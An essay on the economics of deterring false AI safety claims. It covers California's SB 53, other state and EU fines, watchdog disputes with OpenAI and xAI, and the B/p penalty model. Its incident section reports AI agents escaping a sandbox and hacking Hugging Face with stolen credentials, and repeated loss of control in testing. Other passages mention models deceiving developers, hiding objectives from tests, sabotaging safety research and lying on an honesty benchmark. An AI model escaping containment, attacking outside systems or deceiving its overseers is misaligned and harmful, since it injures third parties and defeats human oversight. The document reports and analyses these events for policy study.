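# Audits, fines and false AI safety claims: the economics of deterrence

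## What is a false AI safety claim, and why might a developer make one?

The companies that build the most capable AI models tell the public which dangers they test for, what they will do if a test goes badly and, at each release, what they did. Outsiders can check some of these statements by using the model. Much of the rest concerns events inside the company, such as whether a test ran before or after the release, and readers mostly have to take the developer's word for it. A false AI safety claim is a statement of this kind that is untrue or misleading. A California law, SB 53, forbids the largest developers to make materially false statements about these matters, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) notes that it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Such a ban works only if developers expect to lose more than they gain by breaking it,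 which depends on what a developer stands to gain, how likely it is to get caught and what it would then lose. Economists have long modelled the same decision for tax evaders and polluters.

### Safety frameworks, system cards and process claims

A safety framework is a developer's published document saying how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a group that evaluates AI models, dates the practice to September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to write a framework at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, four more joined later, and METR counted twelve that had published one. California now requires a framework from large frontier developers, meaning those that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. According to the law firm ZwillGen,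 it must cover how the developer assesses and mitigates catastrophic risk, as well as the developer's cybersecurity and internal governance. OpenAI meets this requirement with its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

In most frameworks, the developer names a dangerous level of capability and promises to test for it and to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. The test results therefore determine whether the developer has to apply the expensive safeguards it promised.

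A system card is the report a developer publishes with a particular model. It covers the tests the developer ran, the results and the safeguards in place, whereas the framework covers what the developer will do. According to ZwillGen, a system card can also satisfy the California law's separate requirement to publish a transparency report on each model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months and which cover all its publicly deployed models together.

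These documents contain two kinds of claim. Some are about the model's outputs, such as that it refuses requests for help with a nerve agent or scores 70% on a benchmark. Anyone with an account can check these by prompting the model. Others are process claims, which are about what the developer did internally. OpenAI writes that covered models undergo a suite of evaluations "before deployment". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes how the company contains models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research and closely monitors the models it deploys internally. Users can't tell whether any of this happened by talking to the finished model, because a model that would have passed a test behaves the same way whether or not anyone ran the test.

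Outsiders can have trouble verifying even much simpler facts. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Someone who reads both accounts has little basis for choosing between them except which source they trust more.

Some claims about models are also hard to check. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that testing a model's outputs can show that a capability is present but cannot show that a hidden objective is absent, because a model that conceals the objective during the test leaves the same record as one that never had it. Even the developer may not know whether such a claim is true. With a process claim, somebody inside the company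 knows whether it is true or could find out by reading the logs, and an auditor with enough access could find out too. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe a months-long audit in which the auditors would rerun a sample of the developer's internal evaluations to verify that they "were conducted as described". They report that most outside evaluators today get only the access that ordinary users have.

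The law alone does not close this gap. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a developer may satisfy the letter of a statute by attesting to its own conduct, while the underlying claim remains hard for anyone else to check.

### Lies, carelessness, omissions and broken promises

A developer can end up making a false claim in at least four ways, and penalties can prevent some of these more effectively than others.

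The plainest is the knowing lie. The developer skips a test, knows that it skipped it, and reports the test as done.

A careless misstatement is a false claim that its author believes but has not properly checked. This can easily happen in a large company, where the people who write the system card may not be the people who ran the tests. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reported that a review of its own conduct had found its latest evaluations were three days late. Some of them also lacked basic elicitation techniques, which are methods for drawing out a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed a better process for tracking compliance. It disclosed all this itself, and the entry is not evidence that it had lied, but a firm that tracks its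 own compliance poorly can easily certify something untrue.

A misleading omission gives readers the wrong idea even though every sentence is accurate. Brundage and colleagues observe that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. They also describe a subtler version, in which auditors examine the flagship product and find it well controlled, but don't examine a riskier system elsewhere in the company. Their finding is correct and misleads only if people take it to describe the whole firm, which they will be inclined to do.

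A developer may also make a promise sincerely and later break it. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported that xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 violated a safety policy the company had published that same August. Nobody outside xAI can say whether the company meant to follow the policy when it published it, so the promise could have been sincere or a lie.

Openly changing a promise is different from making a false claim. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with a substantially different one. However, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old text had easily given the impression that Anthropic was committed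 to pausing unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

When a developer's safety promise is vague, it can be unclear whether a claim to have kept it is false. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which it rated as a high cybersecurity risk. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a watchdog group called the Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for such a model and that OpenAI appeared not to have implemented them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also operate independently over long periods, called its own framework's wording "ambiguous", and said that the model had "completed our full testing and governance process". That last statement is true on OpenAI's reading of the framework and false on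 the Midas Project's, in which case OpenAI may still have believed it.

Deterrence works by changing choices, so a penalty can deter a false claim only if the claim resulted from a choice. A knowing lie clearly does. A misleading omission does too, since somebody decides what to leave out, but a penalty can deter it only if the law covers misleading statements as well as false ones and a regulator can prove what readers were led to believe. Nobody chooses to make a careless error, but the company does choose how much to spend on checking, and a penalty for careless statements makes checking more worthwhile. An analysis from the California State Assembly lists an amendment to SB 53 that exempts false statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances", so an honest mistake made after proper checking goes unpunished. That seems right, since a penalty could do little to prevent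 such mistakes and might mostly lead developers to say less.

A broken promise is harder to treat as a false claim. If the developer meant to keep the promise, it was not lying at the time, so a ban on false statements does not cover it. The law can act later, either when the developer decides to depart from its framework, if the law makes the framework binding, or when the developer lies by reporting that it followed the framework. Economic models of deterrence best fit the case where a developer promises a test, skips it and then says that it ran it.

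### What the developer gains

Time is probably the most valuable thing a developer saves by skipping a test. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest in companies that race to release models while also judging whether those models are safe to release. Safety teams come under pressure to narrow their work or sign off early so that the launch stays on schedule. The Decoder, covering OpenAI's framework update of April 2025, mentioned reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI's head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, responded that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". He may well be right, and a shorter review doesn't involve a false claim if the developer describes it accurately. Still, the reports suggest that a company in a hurry will consider cutting testing time.

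Skipping safety work also frees staff and computing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring OpenAI introduced in the summer of 2026 adds about 20% in computing overhead. A developer that falsely claimed to run such monitoring could sell that computing or use it for research. A single pre-release test should take much less computing, since it doesn't run continuously.

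A test result can be expensive for a developer. If it shows that a model has crossed a threshold, the developer must provide the safeguards it promised and perhaps accept a delay. Karnofsky said Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in the newsletter article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). A developer can avoid such a result by not running the test.

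Safety claims can also help a developer win customers' trust. OpenAI lists building trust among the aims of its Preparedness Framework. A company or government agency choosing a supplier would like to know that the supplier does its safety work, but it usually cannot tell. Brundage and colleagues warn that this can lead to adverse selection, in which bad sellers drive out good ones because buyers cannot see quality. Responsible developers pay for the safety work, while less cautious ones "can make similar claims at lower expense" and gain the same trust.

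The last gain is less scrutiny from regulators. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe California's approach as one that trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies have the power to verify what they say. A clean report gives officials little reason to use that power, whereas a developer that admits to skipping a promised test gives them a reason and also reveals that it broke its own framework. Even after a developer has skipped the test and saved the time, lying may therefore look better to it than keeping quiet or telling the truth.

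### The notation and a running example

Six quantities are enough to describe the bet.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| B | Gain from a false claim | What the developer gets by making the false claim instead of doing the work or admitting that it did not |
| a | Audit probability | The chance that an auditor examines a given claim |
| d | Finding probability | The chance that an audit of a false claim uncovers the falsehood |
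| s | Sanction probability | The chance that a discovered falsehood ends in a penalty |
| p | Punishment probability | The overall chance that the developer pays a penalty for a false claim |
| F | Penalty | The money that the developer loses if it pays one |

If only an audit can expose a false claim, then p = a × d × s. If an employee or a leaked document could also expose it, p is higher. Anthropic, for example, has a channel for staff to report breaches of its policy anonymously.

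The audit probability a is defined for each claim rather than for the company as a whole. Anthropic says it will commission a third-party review of its main procedural commitments about once a year, but that review might not check a particular sentence in a system card. The finding probability d depends on how much access the auditors have and how hard the developer tries to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues expect lighter audits to catch mistakes more readily than deception. The probability s can be well below 1, because the developer may argue that the claim was ambiguous or made in good faith, or because the enforcement agency may prefer to bring other cases.

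Suppose a developer has $60 billion in annual revenue and promises in its framework to run a certain test before each release. It skips the test for its newest model, releases the model ten days sooner and states in the system card that it completed the test. The lie is worth B = $20 million to the developer.

B is small for a company with revenue of $60 billion a year, or about $164 million a day. It is a little over 1% of what the developer takes in over the ten days. A low figure is plausible if the existing products keep selling during a delay and most buyers of the new model would still buy it ten days later. Ten days could be worth far more in a close race with a competitor.

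An auditor examines the claim every year, so a = 1. The auditor finds a falsehood of this kind 30% of the time, so d = 0.3, and half of the findings end in a penalty, so s = 0.5. Multiplying the three gives p = 0.15, which means the developer would pay a penalty for 15 out of 100 such lies.

These are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates for any real company, and a = 1 is generous to the regulator. The penalty F has no value yet because it depends on which law the developer has broken.

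## What do the laws forbid, and how have they been enforced so far?

The developer in the running example gains $20 million by reporting a test that it never ran. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, the fine for that false statement is at most $1 million. New York and Illinois have similar maximum fines, while the European Union can fine the company a share of its worldwide turnover. SB 53 does not require anyone to audit the claim. The disputes so far began when a watchdog group compared published documents and when a hacked company noticed the intruder. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI under older, more general laws.

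### What SB 53 requires and bans

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above its computing threshold. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which have revenue above $500 million.

The Act concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. A false claim about what a chatbot does to teenagers' mental health therefore falls outside the Act,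 however much harm it causes.

Section 22757.12 first requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The Act lists ten topics the framework must cover, from thresholds for dangerous capabilities to the security of unreleased models, but sets no standard for any of them. The developer writes its own rules, and the words "comply with" make them binding. It may change them as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer that no longer wants to run a test it promised can therefore lawfully withdraw the promise instead of breaking it.

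Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new model no later than its release. A large developer's report has to summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to follow the framework. The false sentence in the running example would appear in this report. The large developer also sends summaries of its risk assessments for models it uses internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but the public does not see them.

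Subdivision (e) bans frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. It also bans large frontier developers from making such a statement about implementing or complying with their own frameworks. Both rules exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The subdivision does not limit the audience, so on its face it covers statements in interviews, sales documents and letters to officials as well as system cards. It can also cover statements about voluntary policies. According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by the watchdog group the Midas Project, Anthropic wrote a separate and much thinner Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, and left its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy without legal force. If so, departing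 from the detailed policy would not by itself violate the Act. But lying about having followed it still could, because that would be a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

Section 22757.15 makes a large frontier developer liable for a penalty if it makes a banned statement, fails to comply with its own framework, fails to publish or send a required document, or fails to report a safety incident. The amount depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a customer or competitor who catches a developer lying cannot use this section. The Act also leaves open how to count violations. If a developer repeats one false sentence in three system cards, a court might find one violation or three.

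The good-faith exemption applies only to subdivision (e), so it is no defence to a charge of breaking the framework. A developer that skips a promised test is already exposed to a penalty before it reports anything about the test, whatever it believed at the time. If it admits in the system card that it skipped the test, it gives the state evidence of that violation. If it lies, it risks a second penalty, for a total of perhaps $2 million, but it may well escape both.

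The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to every frontier developer, but the penalty applies only to large ones. A start-up with $400 million in revenue and a model above the computing threshold could lie about catastrophic risk and owe no penalty under section 22757.15. The attorney general would have to use another law against it, which the Act permits because it leaves all remedies under existing law in place.

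The Act does not require routine audits either. A framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties, and a transparency report must state how much they were involved, but a developer can apparently meet both requirements by saying that it used none. In the running example, the audit probability a is therefore zero under SB 53 unless the developer hires an auditor or the state opens an investigation.

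The Act relies more on employees. Staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents may report violations to the attorney general or a federal authority, and the developer may not retaliate or use a contract to silence them. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must send the legislature an anonymised annual summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed, which should give outsiders some idea of how often employees come forward.

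### The tougher bill that legislators gave up

An earlier version of the bill was stricter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exemption and dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. They also raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

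Almost every term in the developer's bet changed in its favour. The maximum penalty F fell by 90%. The exemption gives a developer a new argument after someone discovers a falsehood, which lowers the sanction probability s. Without the audits, the term a has no legal minimum, and because contractors are unprotected, fewer people can safely expose a lie by other means.

Legislators may have had to drop the audits and the $10 million maximum fine to get SB 53 signed. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024. Anthropic supported SB 53, but the committee listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, and three other business groups wanted further amendments. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, but nobody can know whether he would have signed it with those provisions.

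### Maximum fines in New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 each allow a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also requires audits. All three state laws cap fines at a fixed amount, regardless of how large the firm is or how much it gained.

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent infringement. The duties on these providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine them began on 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before the duties began, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

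| Law | Maximum fine | Maximum for a developer with $60 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU, AI Act (general-purpose models) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.8 billion |

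The last row needs care because the EU law has no direct counterpart to California's ban on false public statements. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching its duties, which for the most capable models include assessing and reducing "systemic" (very large-scale) risks. It can also fine a provider for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. A false sentence in a system card does not clearly fall into either category, but repeating it when the Commission formally asked for records would fall into the second.

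The state fines may not last. SB 53 gives way to any federal law that preempts it, and *AI companies are testing the limits* reports that the White House called for such preemption in March 2026 without proposing a federal requirement for safety frameworks.

### What the attorney general would have to prove

To punish the lie in the running example, California's attorney general would have to show that the statement was false or misleading, that the error was material, and that the good-faith exemption does not apply.

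Proving that a statement is false should be simple if the state can get the developer's records. For example, if a developer says it completed a test before release, the dates in the test logs will show whether it did. Getting the logs is harder. The Act requires developers to keep any information they redact from published documents for five years, but it has no similar rule for test logs. The ban also covers misleading statements, so the state can act against omissions as well.

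The Act does not define "materially". In other areas of law, a false statement is usually material if it would matter to a reasonable person making a decision. If Anthropic had reported its three-day-late evaluations as on time, the statement would have been false but probably not material. Reporting a test that never ran would be more serious, but the developer could still argue that the model would have passed, so skipping the test made no difference to anyone's safety. The state would presumably answer that, without the test, nobody could have known whether the model would pass.

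To qualify for the exemption, a statement must be both made in good faith and reasonable. A knowing lie is not made in good faith. An executive who signs a system card without asking whether the tests ran may be sincere, but the developer would struggle to argue that the statement was reasonable. The Act does not specify who must prove that a statement qualifies. Its whistleblower section requires the developer to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it had legitimate reasons for punishing an employee, but subdivision (e) has no such rule. Courts often expect the party that relies on an exemption to prove that it qualifies. If a court put the burden on the state instead, the state would need evidence of what people inside the company knew.

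A developer can avoid most of these questions by making claims too vague to be false. One example is "We take misalignment seriously", from OpenAI's response to California's lawsuit. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It is hard to imagine a document that would disprove the claim, because OpenAI employs safety researchers and publishes their work, and "seriously" has no agreed measure. American lawyers call such general praise puffery, and courts usually treat it as opinion that no reasonable person would rely on.

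xAI broke a clearer promise when it released Grok Code Fast 1, before SB 53 took effect. According to *AI companies are testing the limits*, xAI's policy ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty, and Grok Code Fast 1 scored 71.9%. xAI still argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Most commitments fall somewhere between these two in clarity. For example, the word "sufficiently" in OpenAI's promise about models with "High" capability leaves a great deal to OpenAI's judgement.

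### The Midas Project's two allegations

The first public dispute under SB 53 concerned wording of this kind. In February 2026, within weeks of the law taking effect, the Midas Project alleged that GPT-5.3-Codex needed special safeguards against misalignment, intended to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI replied that the model was exempt because it could not work independently for long periods.

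The watchdog had no inside information. It compared the framework with OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, in which the company wrote that it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity and "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project says OpenAI acknowledged much later in the card, on page 29, that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

Based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, OpenAI believed that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but Nolan reports that the company also admitted having no definitive way to assess this. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, rejected the claim that the framework was unclear: "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The commentators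 Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

The state would probably have had trouble punishing this as a false statement, because OpenAI explained its reading of the framework in the system card, which makes it harder to argue that the company meant to deceive. A charge that OpenAI failed to comply with its framework looks stronger, since good faith is no defence and a court would only have to decide what the framework meant. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

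The second allegation needs less interpretation. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it describes as "focused on specific regulatory obligations". Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company committed to assessing each new model for risks of cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assigning it a tier from one to three for each risk. Each tier has particular safeguards.

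In September the Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI had published no tiers for any of its major releases since then: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It alleged at least three violations of SB 53. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that those who set rules have to follow them.

OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. It called that document the foundation of its approach and said the newer one describes how its practices align with regulatory requirements. This is a reasonable answer for cybersecurity, since the company did assess the risk and publish a rating, though on a different scale. The answer is weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess.

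OpenAI promised to assign the tiers. It may have done so privately, but SB 53 also requires a summary of the assessments in the transparency report. Whether or not it assigned them, OpenAI must argue that its work under the older framework counts as compliance with the newer one, and no court has publicly ruled on that.

Both allegations were possible because the evidence was public. Anyone who reads a system card can see that it has no risk tiers. If OpenAI had published a tier for loss of control without doing any assessment, the Midas Project would have found nothing missing. A watchdog that works from published documents can therefore spot omissions easily but is poor at detecting false claims.

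### The Hugging Face incident

The next matter came to light because OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that an AI agent had escaped from a sandbox and carried out the attack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's account that the AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* adds that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It also reports OpenAI's claim that the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

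Before July, outsiders had little way to check what OpenAI said about its sandboxes and monitoring. The hack gave them strong evidence that the containment had failed and that nobody at the company had noticed in time. Outsiders rarely learn of a skipped pre-release test this way, because if the model turns out to be harmless, nothing prompts anyone to ask about the test.

The incident also revived the February dispute. On 25 July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use, the same safeguards that the Midas Project had said were missing for GPT-5.3-Codex. The incident does not prove the earlier allegation, because the hack involved different models in a test environment.

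SB 53 may not have obliged OpenAI to report the hack to the state. Most categories of critical safety incident in the Act require death, bodily injury or actual harm from a catastrophic risk. One other category covers a model that deceives its own developer to subvert its controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Legislators had narrowed parts of the definition to actual harm in the same amendments that reduced the fine.

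A group of state attorneys general nevertheless wrote to OpenAI on 4 August. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the other signatories complained that the company had "failed to confirm" that its supposedly isolated environment was isolated. That criticism bears on the good-faith exemption. OpenAI may have sincerely believed that its sandbox was secure, but if it never checked, its assurances may not have been reasonable. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* notes that the coalition thought the company might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws.

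California went further and opened a formal investigation. At the end of September, the state Attorney General's office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The office said it was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law.

The federal government was also investigating. CBS News (2026) reported in October, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. The commission reportedly asked about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios (2026) then reported, in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, that it also wanted testimony from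 Anthropic's executives. The commission is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, which could cover a false safety claim without any law specific to AI. A subpoena does not mean that the commission has found a violation.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business practices, language that *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* calls intentionally broad. Public nuisance law lets officials ask a court to stop conduct that endangers the public. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the suit, Bonta argued that the public should not have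 to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

Much of the complaint is about dangerous conduct. It alleges that OpenAI removed protections from models during training and testing, knew that these models could behave destructively, and ran them in a flawed environment. The rest is about false claims. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests "under strict control and with constant oversight", and told customers about robust monitoring and secure sandboxes. According to the state, OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and had failed to follow its own internal policies. The quoted phrase is the state's description of what OpenAI said. The exact words will matter in court, because monitoring records could contradict a claim of "constant oversight", while "strict control" is closer to puffery.

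The complaint's caption and opening allegations don't cite SB 53, although the complaint accuses OpenAI of misdescribing its safety procedures, which is close to what subdivision (e) forbids. The Digital Compliance Bureau's blog post *California v. OpenAI* also treats the case as one under the Unfair Competition Law rather than an AI statute. SB 53 could still be relevant, because California courts allow a plaintiff in such a case to use a breach of another statute as the "unlawful" practice.

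The older laws have advantages for the state. Section 22757.15 of SB 53 provides only for a fine, whereas Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He is also seeking civil penalties, which are $2,500 per violation according to the compliance blog. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can generally win a claim about deceptive statements by showing that they were likely to deceive the public, without proving intent. The nuisance claim does not depend on statements, so the state could lose its claims about OpenAI's statements and still obtain an order about how the company tests models.

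OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that since the incident the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. Bonta, quoted by Barmann (2026) in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety.

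The two sides also disagree about the investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The state says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with publicly available material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Pusateri said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to do so. If the state's account is accurate, an enforcer with subpoena power could not get the company's full records before it sued, even though everyone agrees that the incident it was investigating took place.

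## How large must a penalty be when most false claims go unpunished?

The developer in the running example gains $20 million by lying about its test and is penalized for such lies only 15% of the time. A $20 million fine would not deter the developer, because it would usually pay nothing. The fine would have to be about $133 million. That figure comes from a simple economic model of crime. The model also implies that the cheapest way to stop lying is to audit very rarely and impose enormous fines, but this is much more doubtful as advice to a regulator of AI companies.

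### The deterrence condition

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice. People commit an offence if they expect to get more from it than from anything else they could do with their time and resources. Becker writes the expected utility of an offence, meaning the average satisfaction it brings, as

EU = p × U(Y − F) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

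Here Y is the offender's income from the offence and U(Y) is the satisfaction that this income brings. The offender receives Y whether or not they are punished and, with probability p, also pays the penalty F.

A risk-neutral firm cares only about how much money it makes on average, so U drops out. Lying earns the firm B for certain and costs it F with probability p, for an average profit of B − pF. B already measures the gain over the honest alternatives, so the profit from honesty is zero. Lying therefore doesn't pay if

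p × F ≥ B, or equivalently F ≥ B/p

If the two sides are equal, the firm has no reason to prefer either course, and economists usually assume it obeys the law.

In the running example, B/p is $20 million divided by 0.15, or about $133 million. If the developer told 100 such lies, it would gain $2 billion and pay 15 fines of $133 million, which also come to about $2 billion.

| Punishment probability (p) | Smallest penalty that deters a $20 million lie |
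|---|---|
| 0.5 | $40 million |
| 0.15 | $133 million |
| 0.05 | $400 million |

The required penalty is very sensitive to p when p is small. A drop in p from 0.5 to 0.49 raises it by less than $1 million, but a drop from 0.05 to 0.04 raises it by $100 million. Since p = a × d × s, halving any of the three probabilities doubles the penalty. An auditor who examined the claim once every three years instead of every year would cut p from 0.15 to 0.05.

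The condition also shows why taking the gain away from the liars a regulator catches isn't enough. If a court made the developer hand over $20 million each time it was caught, the developer would still make $17 million per lie on average. An order to give up profits, like the one California is seeking against OpenAI, would do little on its own to deter a company that expected to escape detection most of the time.

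### Should the penalty depend on the gain or the harm?

A penalty of B/p cancels the offender's gain on average. A regulator could instead charge the offender for the harm done, H, by setting the penalty at H/p. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, calls this the multiplier principle, under which a violator with a one-in-four chance of punishment should pay four times the harm. Craswell argues, however, that other penalties can often deter just as well. Perry and Kantorowicz-Reznichenko draw a similar distinction for punitive damages, between making offenders bear the harm they cause and deterring them absolutely by taking their gains.

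Charging offenders for the harm they cause deliberately lets some offences go ahead. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, give the example of a firm that can either discharge a pollutant or pay to transport it to a disposal site. If the firm expects to pay for exactly the harm it causes, it will pollute only when transport would cost more than the harm, and in those cases society is better off if it does.

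False safety claims rarely have a justification like this. Skipping a test may have some social value, since people get a useful model ten days sooner. But the developer could provide the same benefit by skipping the test and saying so, or by first withdrawing the promise, as SB 53 allows. *Should the Characteristics of Victims and Criminals Count?* (Friedman, 1993) argues that theft that merely replaces a purchase is never efficient, because if your television is worth more to me than to you, I can buy it. A lie about a test similarly replaces an honest disclosure. If customers and officials would have accepted the early release, the developer had no need to deceive them, and if they would have objected, the lie took that decision away from them. There may be exceptions, such as when an official would badly overreact to a harmless delay in testing, but they don't seem common enough to base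 a penalty on.

Economists disagree about whether an offender's gains should count as a benefit to society. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974, first published 1970) doubts that society places any positive value on what a murderer or arsonist gains from the crime. Friedman counts offenders' gains like anyone else's. The disagreement matters little for false safety claims, because those who make them could nearly always be honest instead. Becker shows that if an offence always does more harm than good, and catching and punishing offenders costs nothing, the best penalty is one high enough to stop the offence completely. The natural minimum penalty for false safety claims is therefore B/p.

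To base a penalty on B, the regulator has to estimate it. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, point out that a small underestimate can remove all the deterrence. If an offender gains $1,000 and the court sets the penalty at its estimate of $950, the offender makes a $50 profit whether the offence does $2,000 of harm or $200,000. In their example, gains and harms both vary between $1 and $100. When courts misjudge each by at most $1, social welfare falls by 32% under gain-based penalties and by less than 1% under harm-based ones. When courts can misjudge the harm by as much as $25, the losses are 35% under gain-based penalties and 4% under harm-based ones.

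The same thing could happen in the running example. If the regulator thought the lie was worth $15 million, it would set the fine at $100 million. The developer would pay $15 million on average and make a $5 million profit.

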